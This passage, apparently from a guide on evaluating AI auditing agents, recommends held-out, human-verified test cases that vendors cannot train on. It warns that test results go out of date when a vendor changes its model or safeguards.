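Past cases also contain only the misconduct that somebody noticed. If the current agent, the candidate and the AI auditor all miss the same overpayment, it won't appear in the records or in the results. The firm needs some cases that people have checked against actual costs, and it should withhold some of these from every vendor so that none can train its agent on them.

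Test results can go out of date quickly. A vendor may change its product's underlying model, safeguards or surrounding software, and any of these changes could affect how the agent behaves. A firm that tests its standby agent in January and needs it in October may be switching to a model it has never tried.
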